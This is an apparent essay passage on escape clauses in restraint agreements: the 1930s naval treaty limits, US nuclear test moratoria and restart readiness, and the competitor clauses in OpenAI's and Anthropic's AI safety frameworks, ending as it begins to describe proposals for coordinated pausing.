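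Wright also mentions a hedge that Britain had acquired by accident. Four twin 15-inch mountings, built during the First World War, were in storage at Devonport. In April 1937 officials suggested using them on an extra battleship, which would have avoided the wait for new guns. Nothing came of the suggestion then, but the mountings eventually went into HMS *Vanguard*, which was completed in 1946, too late for the Second World War.

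Because of the American hedge, the North Carolinas entered service poorly protected against guns as large as their own. Their designers had planned the armour to withstand 14-inch shells, and could not thicken it when they fitted bigger guns because the 35,000-ton limit still applied. The next American class, the South Dakotas, had 16-inch guns and armour to match from the start, but the navy soon worried that they were too slow.

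The exchangeable turret was only part of the American advantage. Wright points out that the two navies had different schedules and industrial constraints. The United States could leave the question open until the summer of 1937, but an exchangeable turret would have been little help to a navy that had to order its guns in 1936. Similarly, a developer hoping to respond quickly to a rival's training run would have to look at whichever input takes longest to obtain, since spare chips won't help if it is short of engineers.

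### Ninety days to a new battleship limit

On 12 February 1938 Japan refused to tell the United States what warships it was building. It argued that exchanging information would not help without limits on numbers, according to the chronology *EVENTS LEADING UP TO WORLD WAR II*. Naval attachés in Tokyo had already reported that Japan might build one or more ships of up to 50,000 tons, according to a telegram in the US State Department's published records.

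The Americans wanted to be free to build bigger battleships, but Article 25 allowed this only if a non-party had a ship over the limits, and they could not prove that one existed. On 8 March Hull (1938) admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence". He thought Article 26 legally safer, even though its text covers only changes to the year's building programme, not ships over the size limit. Later that month, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he accepted Article 25 and proposed that the parties say Japan's refusal to give information left them no alternative but to accept reports that it was building over the limits.

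The reports were right, and if anything their estimates were too low. Wright says that British and American officials expected Japan's new ships to be at least 43,000 tons. The *Yamato*, which Japan had begun in November 1937, had 18-inch guns and was well over 60,000 tons. Had the parties insisted on proof, they would have stayed bound while Japan built the largest battleships in the world. But treating secrecy as evidence also makes a clause easier to abuse, because any country's refusal to disclose its plans becomes a reason to escalate. The Japanese press agency Domei reported naval circles in Tokyo saying that Japan would have to build bigger ships if others exceeded 35,000 tons (Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*), which was disingenuous because Japan was already building the *Yamato*.

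Washington gave formal notice around 1 April (Papers Past's *NAVAL FORCE*). France said it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit. Japan did not intend to reply, according to the Evening Post's *JAPAN NOT REPLYING* (1938).

Over the following three months, the three parties bargained among themselves. The United States began by refusing any upper limit. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* describes a meeting on 12 April at which the French feared that having no limit would set off a race in continental Europe, perhaps extending to smaller ships. Lord Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, argued that even a high limit was better than none. Britain also had separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union, and could not tell them its plans until it knew the new limit.

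On 3 May Hull offered 45,000 tons, with guns still limited to 16 inches, and called it the lowest figure he could accept. Britain wanted something nearer 40,000. A 45,000-ton ship that met its requirements would have been more than 110 feet wide, too wide for its home dockyards. Hull then gave the British a choice between 45,000 tons and "complete freedom" for every party. The treaty text doesn't support Wright's claim that departures needed everyone's agreement. After three months the United States could have built what it liked, so Britain had little to bargain with.

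The three governments signed a protocol on 30 June, just as the waiting period ran out. It raised the displacement limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons but kept the gun limit unchanged. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain the same day, and Britain promised to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being in the hope that other European navies would too (Hansard, 1938). Italy joined in December, according to the record of the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

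The new limit came about four and a half months after Japan's refusal in February. This delay was tolerable because battleships were slow to build. The *North Carolina* took about 42 months from keel laying to commissioning, so a three-month wait was about 7% of that time. The wait also didn't stop design work. American designers were already sketching battleships of more than 49,000 tons before the United States gave notice. But if AI developers are only a few months apart, a three-month wait could use up the whole lead that the clause was supposed to protect.

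All three parties gained the same right in June 1938, but the results differed widely. The United States built the four Iowa-class battleships, which entered service from 1943. Britain laid down *Lion* and *Temeraire* in mid-1939, each of about 40,550 tons with nine 16-inch guns. War broke out within months, and Britain never finished either ship.

### Did the clauses prolong restraint?

Some historians give the clauses little credit. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939* attributes the Washington limits to a temporary settlement of differences between the United States, Britain and Japan, especially over China, and to a wish to spend less. On this view, the treaties lasted as long as that settlement did, and the 1936 clauses reflected its end. Wright likewise considers the 1938 increase inevitable in many respects, partly because the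 35,000-ton limit forced designers to make so many compromises. The early American sketches support him. The US Navy wanted larger ships for its own reasons, and Japan's secrecy gave it legal grounds to build them.

The argument for the clauses is that the treaty's limits on guns, aircraft carriers, cruisers and submarines survived, as did the exchange of building plans. In eight weeks the United States went from rejecting any ceiling on battleships to proposing one. Hull said this was largely because of British arguments, which the obligation to consult gave Britain the occasion to make. The treaty lasted until 3 September 1939, when Britain suspended it under a separate wartime article, according to a US State Department letter (1939). By contrast, Japan's notice under the Washington treaty's withdrawal clause had released every party from all of that treaty's obligations.

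I̶t̶ is harder to show that the surviving limits changed what anyone built.

The Americans had arrived at 45,000 tons by studying their own needs, so the new ceiling may have constrained them very little. Wright also says that, of the six countries working on new battleships in the mid-1930s, only Britain, France and the United States felt they had to meet the limits. Germany and Italy officially stayed within the system. Accusing them of cheating would have required solid evidence, which nobody had, and Article 25 applied only to ships built by non-parties.

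The clauses probably helped three friendly governments keep limiting one another's navies for about two more years. They did nothing to restrain Japan, whose warship building had led those governments to invoke them.

An AI agreement could allow a similarly proportionate response. If a developer outside the agreement trained a model above the agreed cap, members could raise the cap only as far as they needed to respond, while keeping their reporting rules and other limits. However, a departure under Article 25 lasted for the rest of the treaty's life, and the article had no provision for restoring the 35,000-ton limit if Japan stopped building.

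## Nuclear test moratoria and readiness to resume testing

Interwar navies could keep their shipyards busy with cruisers and destroyers while they were not building battleships. Nuclear weapons scientists had no such obvious alternative when their governments stopped testing, because they relied on test explosions to learn whether a design worked. The United States has stopped testing twice. During the first pause, from 1958 to 1961, it kept its test sites partly ready, and President John F. Kennedy said afterwards that nobody could keep leading scientists waiting on standby. The second pause began in 1992 and has lasted 34 years. For most of that time, the weapons laboratories have had billions of dollars a year to study weapons without test explosions.

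### Promises without a treaty

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the Soviet Union went on testing for a few days before stopping. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that the Soviet tests released the United States from its offer but that it would not test for the time being.

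Each government had made its own promise and could change it alone. Time reported in 1959 that the United States and Britain had extended their suspensions by two months, to 31 December, and that the Soviet Union had said it would not test until somebody else did. The Soviet condition was a loosely worded escape clause. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, so taken literally, the condition was met a year and a half before the Soviet Union resumed testing. There was also no inspection, and negotiators were still arguing about whether seismometers could reliably detect an underground explosion.

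Some American politicians wanted to resume testing, including Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, who argued in the autumn of 1959 for underground tests so that the country would not fall behind (Time, *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*). On 29 December, Eisenhower announced that the suspension would lapse at the end of the year (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, 1959). The United States considered itself "free to resume" but would announce any resumption in advance, and its laboratories would continue weapons research. It did not test for another 20 months, though its only obligation was to give notice.

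### What the test sites kept ready

During the pause, the United States kept some of its ability to resume testing. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme, had two main test sites, one in Nevada and one at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll. The day after Eisenhower's statement, an officer in its test branch drafted a public explanation of their condition, *Public Announcement of EPG Phase-Down* (Bankhardt, 1959). According to the draft, the AEC had mothballed some of the Eniwetok equipment to protect it from the corrosive air and sent the rest elsewhere, and about 400 contractor employees would look after the site. In Nevada the AEC had kept digging, because holes and tunnels took a long time to prepare, and it expected to be able to test underground within a few months of a decision. The draft's stated reason for staying ready was that the United States did not want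 to be outstripped if the Soviet Union resumed testing.

Like the American battleship designers with their exchangeable turrets, the AEC had taken precautions over the input that took longest to obtain, at least for underground tests. The draft describes no similar arrangement for people. Before every test series, the AEC had to assemble construction, support and scientific staff, most of whom returned to their normal jobs afterwards. This was ordinary practice, unrelated to the moratorium, but it meant that by 1961 nobody had assembled a full test team for almost three years.

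### The Soviet resumption

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 nuclear tests in two months, mostly in the atmosphere. The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), the text of Kennedy's television address of 2 March 1962, says the Soviet Union had prepared the tests in secret for many months while its diplomats negotiated at Geneva.

Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place in Nevada on 15 September. Ten days was far less than the few months in Bankhardt's draft, presumably because some of the tunnels were ready. Atmospheric tests took much longer. Kennedy announced on 2 November that he was ordering preparations, and authorised the series on 2 March. The first device exploded near Christmas Island in the Pacific on 25 April 1962. Counting from the order to prepare,

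restart time = 2 November 1961 to 25 April 1962 = 174 days, or about 25 weeks

By then almost eight months had passed since the first Soviet test. Part of the delay was Kennedy's choice. He waited two months before ordering preparations, and in March he still offered to cancel the series if the Soviet Union signed a treaty before it began. But he also said preparations had continued at full speed during his review, so once he had ordered them, the tests probably could not have started much earlier than they did.

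Kennedy said the Soviet tests had not by themselves produced superiority, but they had given Soviet laboratories enough data for two or three years of analysis, and a further series without an American response might be dangerous. The Soviet Union had now carried out 30 tests in the range from one to five megatons, compared with 20 American ones before the moratorium. Kennedy had good reason to emphasise Soviet gains because he was trying to persuade the public to accept new fallout, which makes his admission that the balance had not yet shifted more believable.

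### Kennedy's case against standby

Late in the address, Kennedy considered and rejected another moratorium during which the United States would stay constantly ready to test. He said that "we cannot keep top-flight scientists concentrating on the preparation of an experiment" that might never happen and had no known date. Nor, he said, could large laboratories stay alert while they waited for another country to break its word. His administration had studied the option and found it "impossible of execution".

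This argument is partly about motivation. Able people want their work to produce results, and Kennedy noted that the problem was worse in a free society, where they could choose to do something else. The lack of new data was another part of the argument. American scientists had repeatedly analysed the results of the 1958 atmospheric tests, and Kennedy said in an earlier passage that they could learn nothing more from them. A laboratory without new data has little to offer even the people who are willing to stay.

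A government that plans to break a moratorium can choose the date it prepares for. Soviet scientists preparing for September 1961 could work towards real tests on their own government's schedule, while the side that meant to keep its promise had to prepare for an unknown date. Similarly, an AI company secretly planning a forbidden training run could give its engineers a deadline, but its rivals' engineers would be rehearsing for something that might never happen.

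However, Kennedy did not say how many scientists had left or how his administration had tested the idea. The ten-day restart in Nevada also suggests that "impossible" was too strong, at least for small underground tests in existing tunnels.

### The safeguards of 1963

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, made their support conditional on four safeguards, which Kennedy accepted:

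1. The United States would continue an active programme of underground tests.
2. It would maintain modern laboratories with research good enough to attract and keep scientists.
3. It would keep the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly.
4. It would improve its ability to detect other countries' tests.

The third safeguard was a form of the standby that Kennedy had called impossible 17 months earlier. This time, the first two safeguards gave the same scientists real experiments to do while they waited. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) counts 928 tests in total at the Nevada site. Of these, 100 were atmospheric, which leaves 828 underground, and most of those took place after the treaty.

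To stay ready for atmospheric tests, the United States needed dedicated facilities and equipment, including a base on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and aircraft fitted out as flying laboratories. From 1965 scientists also used the aircraft to observe solar eclipses, which put the crews and instruments to use. The United States never resumed atmospheric testing, and in November 1993 Congress ended the requirement to stay ready for it. The U.S. Code still forbids spending any appropriated money on maintaining the capability.

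The underground programme, which produced results every year, stayed in working order until politicians stopped it in 1992, while the idle capability for atmospheric testing disappeared. That fits Kennedy's argument, but another explanation is that governments had less and less reason to pay for the capability, because fallout had made atmospheric tests very unpopular and the laboratories had learned to do most of what they needed underground.

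### A ban that any foreign test could lift

On 3 August 1992 Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon proposed an amendment, recorded in the Congressional Record, that would allow money for nuclear tests only under new restrictions. It became law that autumn as the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment. The law halted testing for nine months and then permitted a small number of tests, mainly for safety and reliability. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993, and the United States carried out none of the permitted tests.

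After 30 September 1996 the law prohibited all underground tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". A single test by any foreign state was enough to end the whole ban at once, and the law had no provision for restoring it. This escape clause was much blunter than the one in Article 25 of the 1936 naval treaty. It required no notice, consultation or waiting period, and no finding that the foreign test affected American security.

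India's test in May 1998 ended the prohibition after less than 20 months. Pakistan tested within weeks, and North Korea began testing in 2006. The United States still did not test, and successive presidents pledged to maintain a voluntary moratorium. The legal restraints on testing did not get firmer. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would ban all nuclear explosions, and the treaty has never entered into force. Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023.

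The clause gave poor protection against the rivals that mattered. India's tests changed little for the American arsenal, and the clause could be triggered only once. By the time US officials accused China of testing in secret, India, Pakistan and North Korea had already carried out at least six test campaigns. The clause may have worked better politically, because it gave senators who worried about foreign tests a reason to accept an end to American ones, and the restraint outlasted the clause. Kennedy promised in 1962 never again to offer an uninspected moratorium, but the United States has observed a moratorium since 1992 without any right to inspect another country's test site.

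### How readiness went from days to years

| Date | Type of test | Time to resume |
|---|---|---|
| September 1961 | Underground, in Nevada | 10 days (actual) |
| November 1961 to April 1962 | Atmospheric, over the Pacific | 174 days (actual) |
| 1993 | Underground | 24 to 36 months (official goal) |
| 2003 | Underground | 18 months (target set by Congress for October 2006) |
| 2022 | Underground, using an existing weapon and limited diagnostics | 36 months (official expectation) |

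In a 1993 directive, Clinton set a range of 24 to 36 months for readiness to resume nuclear testing. In the early 2000s the Bush administration wanted to be able to resume faster, and Congress wrote an 18-month target into law, but the target did not last. The Congressional Research Service describes Clinton's range as the current goal.

The expectation set under President Biden in 2022 is weaker than it looks, because it covers a fairly simple test, using a stockpile weapon and few instruments, and assumes that the government will overcome the legal and regulatory barriers to meeting the deadline. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which now runs the weapons laboratories, has not funded readiness as a separate programme since fiscal year 2010. It relies on its other experiments to keep the necessary people and equipment ready.

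The Congressional Research Service cites a 2012 National Academies of Sciences study which found that environmental, health and safety rules do more to determine the official restart times than technical requirements or the need to restore equipment. A president could declare a national emergency and waive those rules, so the real restart time might be well under three years, though nobody has tried this. Comparing 36 months with the ten days of 1961 is also a little unfair, because the laboratories had tested three years earlier and had tunnels ready.

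Nuclear arsenals change slowly enough that a government can accept needing two or three years to resume testing, but a frontier AI developer could not accept a delay that long.

### What weapons scientists did instead

A 1988 provision of the U.S. Code provided for work on non-explosive testing and detection so that the United States would be ready if it later joined a nuclear test ban. Clinton's 1993 directive turned this kind of work into stockpile stewardship, a programme for maintaining nuclear weapons without exploding them.

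In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress plutonium with high explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States carried out 34 of these between the start of the moratorium and May 2024, and the NNSA plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade. In hydrodynamic experiments, scientists replace the plutonium with a material that cannot sustain a chain reaction and put it under so much pressure that it flows like a liquid. Lasers and pulsed-power machines reproduce some of the temperatures and pressures inside an exploding weapon. Scientists use these results and the records of past nuclear tests to check computer models of how a weapon behaves.

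This answers Kennedy's complaint about the 1958 data fairly directly. After 1992, weapons scientists had machines that kept producing new measurements, and some of the work was scientifically interesting in its own right. The National Ignition Facility in California became the first laboratory to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers put in.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), Congress gave the NNSA's research, technology and engineering programme $3.3 billion for fiscal 2026, plus $368 million in a separate law, and the administration requested $4.6 billion for 2027. The research budget was about 16% of the whole weapons account, which received $20.4 billion before supplements. It is a better guide to the cost of giving the scientists other work than the whole account,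 much of which pays for refurbishing warheads and building factories.

### Did the skills survive?

Officials who rely on the programme say it works. The directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, assess the stockpile every year. In 2024 the NNSA's administrator said there were "no technical reasons" to resume testing. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, has also said there is no scientific or military justification for it. These are informed judgements, but the laboratory directors are partly assessing their own work.

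The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was less comfortable. Its report *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) examined a 20-year plan for the facilities and people that stewardship depends on. The laboratories' main experimental facilities were already 20 years old on average in 2022. Two of the most important, the National Ignition Facility and the Z machine in New Mexico, need refurbishment to reduce the risk of catastrophic failure.

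The plan covered staff in much less detail. The NNSA had asked its contractors what additional scientific and technical staff they would need, and their estimates totalled $1.2 billion a year for 20 years, more than the agency had expected to spend on additional staff, programmes and facilities combined. NNSA officials thought the figures were unreliable, partly because the laboratories had interpreted the question differently. They did not finish the analysis, so after three decades of stewardship the agency still had no dependable estimate of what it would cost to maintain its workforce.

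None of this evidence shows directly whether the laboratories could still carry out an explosive test. A physicist who was 30 at the time of the last test, in September 1992, is now 64. Underground subcritical experiments in Nevada use some of the same skills, such as handling plutonium and recording a very fast event in a single attempt, but they give no practice in containing a nuclear explosion. Knowledge of how the weapons work has probably survived much better than practical experience of testing them, though only a test could confirm this.

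### Calls to test again since October 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War, his administration's name for the defence department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy is the department that tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so constantly without exploding them. Some people thought Trump meant explosive tests and others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle which.

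In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told senators that the administration had not decided how to test or what a testing programme would look like. He said there had been no discussions of atmospheric tests, but he did not rule out underground explosions. He repeated the charge that Russia and China had carried out explosive tests underground, and said this put a country that wasn't testing at an "intolerable disadvantage". Russia and China deny the charge and some experts dispute it, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (*State Dept*, 2026).

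The dispute partly concerns very small explosions. The United States interprets the CTBT's "zero-yield" standard as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Since 2019 the State Department has accused Russia of experiments that exceed this limit. A National Academies report suggested that Russia and China may consider some such experiments allowed. The NNSA's administrator, Williams (2026), repeated the accusation against China to a House committee in April.

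Despite the speeches, the administration's 2027 request had no budget line for nuclear testing (ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026)). That month Energy Secretary Chris Wright stressed the value of non-explosive tests in Nevada (ExchangeMonitor's *EnergySec stresses importance of NNSS and non-explosive tests* (2026)). The Senate Armed Services Committee asked the NNSA for a briefing on its readiness for explosive tests. But another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, told a military conference in 2026 that suspected Chinese tests justified American preparations to resume testing, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

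On 30 September 2026, the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connected the experiment to the allegations against China. A "decoupled" test takes place in a large cavity, which weakens the shock that reaches distant seismometers. The AEC was studying this method in 1959. Bankhardt's draft describes conventional explosions at Winnfield, Louisiana, whose early results suggested that a cavity could reduce the signal more than tenfold.

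Russia has said it will answer an American test with its own. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk (2026) reported that on 24 September 2026 a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium and repeated a warning President Putin had given the previous November. The Russian news agency RIAMO (2026) reported that the White House had still not said whether Trump meant nuclear explosions, or when and where any tests would happen. By the autumn of 2026 the United States had neither resumed explosive testing nor formally given up the moratorium.

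One former Trump official had earlier argued that the NNSA should move to immediate test readiness so that a president could respond quickly to rivals. This would shorten the American restart time, but Russia already treats the order to prepare as a threat. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that specialists who oppose testing think rivals would gain more from it, because they expect other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, makes the same argument. The United States has carried out 1,054 tests and has better computers, so it has more to lose if every country starts collecting new data.

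### Whether substitute work did better than standby

Kennedy was largely right that standby readiness is hard to maintain. Readiness for atmospheric testing lapsed, separate funding for underground readiness ended, and resuming testing would now officially take up to three years. He might have been surprised by how long laboratories could remain productive without testing. Stockpile stewardship gave scientists work with its own results and deadlines, so their work did not depend on whether or when another country would break the moratorium.

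However, stockpile stewardship was mainly a replacement for testing and only secondarily a way to stay ready to test. It made restraint last by reducing what the United States would gain from resuming tests. A president who can certify the stockpile without explosions has less need for a quick restart and less to fear from a rival's test. This probably explains why the 1992 ban lapsed in 1998 with so little effect.

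Funding for substitute work doesn't fully explain American restraint. The Soviet Union collapsed just before the American moratorium began, and none of the countries that have tested openly since 1996 was close to the United States in nuclear strength. Russia and China also stopped open testing, though by Hecker's account they had less data and weaker computers, so evidently not every government needed generous substitute work to hold back. If the accusations of secret tests are true, Russia and China may have held back less than they claimed.

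The substitute for testing also suited the job, because for most of the period American scientists were maintaining weapons whose designs they had already tested. That is starting to change. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the NNSA has a new programme to develop and prototype weapons faster, for which the administration requested $499 million in 2027, up from $305 million for the offices it combines. Some analysts worry that new warhead designs will lead to demands for explosive tests because the designs are untested.

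An AI developer that pauses frontier training is in that second position from the start. It could keep its researchers busy with safety work, post-training and small models, which many of them might find more rewarding than waiting. But its competitors are trying to build the next model, and the developer would learn only part of how to do that from studying its existing models.

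## AI company policies that loosen when a competitor moves ahead

OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of their restraint depend on what rivals do, and each company judges for itself whether the condition holds. The American ban on nuclear testing also depended on what other countries did, but India's 1998 test was a public event, so nobody had to argue about whether it had lifted the ban.

The conditions for loosening appear in the companies' safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards such a model needs. A company is supposed to wait until its safeguards are ready, and a competitor clause covers what happens if a rival goes ahead without waiting.

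### OpenAI's clause on marginal risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability, High and Critical, for models in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified them.

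The competitor clause applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

1. it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
2. it publicly acknowledges the change;
3. it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

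When OpenAI announced the framework, it summarised the trigger as a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had focused on that sentence. The framework itself also covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it, which outsiders would find much harder to check.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, recommends whether to loosen the policy. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Nobody outside OpenAI has to agree that a rival's safeguards are inadequate.

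Rivals' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the advisory group reviews the safeguards for an ordinary deployment, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The three conditions do not apply to that judgement, but OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

The clause has no provision for raising the safeguards again. Suppose that two developers each block 90% of dangerous requests, and that attackers always use the least protected model, so ten requests in 100 succeed. A third developer then releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60%, and 40 in 100 succeed. The first two could drop to 65% without raising that number, since attackers already prefer the third model. If they do, and the third developer later improves its safeguards to 95%, attackers will move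 to the other two models and 35 requests in 100 will succeed, three and a half times as many as at the start.

OpenAI might avoid this outcome. One could read its first condition as applying for as long as the lower safeguards last, and its review of the next deployment might catch the problem. But this would again depend on OpenAI's own judgement.

The wording may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach, but in August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds, classing the Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes stricter requirements, including written safety cases and a review before a model moves to each new stage.

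### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, explains that the promise also covered deployment. It remained in later versions until February 2026.

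The promised pause did not depend on what other developers were doing. However, Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The policy in effect already had an escape clause, though many readers took the promise to be firmer.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise to pause. It separated the plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The latest version, 3.4, dates from 8 July. An appendix lists three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do.

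In the first case, Anthropic is ahead. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The obligation lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The policy doesn't define a significant lead in months, and the obligation can end even if the competitor that closes the gap is careful.

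In the second situation, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In the third, a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

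None of these covers a careless competitor that is level with Anthropic or just behind it. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but a company acting alone could always do that.

The two promises to delay also apply only to very advanced models. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and looks likely to keep accelerating. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year, reported by WPXI, does not settle whether the company has reached this threshold. METR looked at well-specified tasks over one year, while Anthropic's test compares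 progress in overall capabilities with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much.

### Who has to prove what

| | OpenAI: a rival is careless | Anthropic: it has a clear lead | Anthropic: all close rivals are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI confirms that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make a strong safety argument |
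| Effect | OpenAI may lower its required safeguards | Anthropic delays until it can make a strong safety argument | Anthropic delays until it matches its rivals' protections |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | Anthropic, using its "best judgment" | Anthropic, using its "best judgment" |
| What the company must publish | An acknowledgement, and information showing that it is still more careful than the rival | Regular risk reports, with a comparison of competitors if it relies on their risks to justify going ahead | The same |
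| What remains if restraint loosens | Safeguards better than the rival's | Anthropic's company plans, including its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | The same |
| Does restraint return? | The clause doesn't require it | Yes, if Anthropic regains a clear lead | Yes, if all close rivals become careful again |

OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can show that a rival lacks them, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that all its close rivals are careful. When the evidence is poor, OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards, but Anthropic does not have to delay.

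Companies usually have poor evidence about their competitors. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether one of the situations in its policy applies. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in a post that the company had paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If so, OpenAI would struggle to confirm rigorously that a rival's safeguards were worse than its own. The American navy had the same trouble in 1938, when it suspected Japan of building oversized battleships but could not prove it.

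Anthropic's policy is better than OpenAI's because its commitments depend on ongoing conditions, so they can apply again when those conditions return, and because it makes it harder for managers to use a rival's conduct as an excuse. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve the risk reports, which are published every three to six months. But if a report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must both approve it. Anthropic must also explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to warn the public and seek regulation. All these approvals still come from within Anthropic's own governance.

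### Why not promise to stop regardless?

Anthropic says it made the change because catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Keeping a promise to pause might therefore make the world less safe.

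The argument also supports using conditional promises to get others to cooperate. A company that commits to match careful competitors gives them a reason to be careful and to show that they are. An unconditional promise gives them no such reward, because they benefit from the restraint whatever they do. But Anthropic's second situation requires all close competitors to be careful, so a single holdout cancels the reward for everyone else.

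In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, and many now expected Anthropic to do nothing that would seriously interfere with its business. He also asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

A self-judged clause also lets two companies each cite the other as a reason to loosen safeguards. In principle, OpenAI's third condition limits this, since two developers cannot each be more protective than the other. If all developers had OpenAI's clause and judged one another accurately, safeguards would fall only to just above those of the least careful developer. In practice, companies cannot see each other's safeguards well. Felstead suggests that each laboratory may believe it is more careful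 than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, in which case all of them could sincerely invoke such a clause.

The case for Anthropic's change is strongest for long pauses. A developer that stopped for a year would probably lose its place at the frontier, but in the earlier example a six-week pause shortened a 12-week lead by only about five weeks. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to pause for a limited time and made only longer pauses depend on what its rivals did. It also acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers continued. Later in 2026 both companies held back work without any agreement that rivals would do the same, which suggests that competition doesn't rule out short unilateral pauses. However, the companies chose when to hold back and for how long, so outsiders could not have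 relied on these pauses in advance.

### Agreeing to pause together

A joint pause would replace each company's guesses about its rivals with terms that all of them accept. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who were then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published an early design in September 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed five steps:

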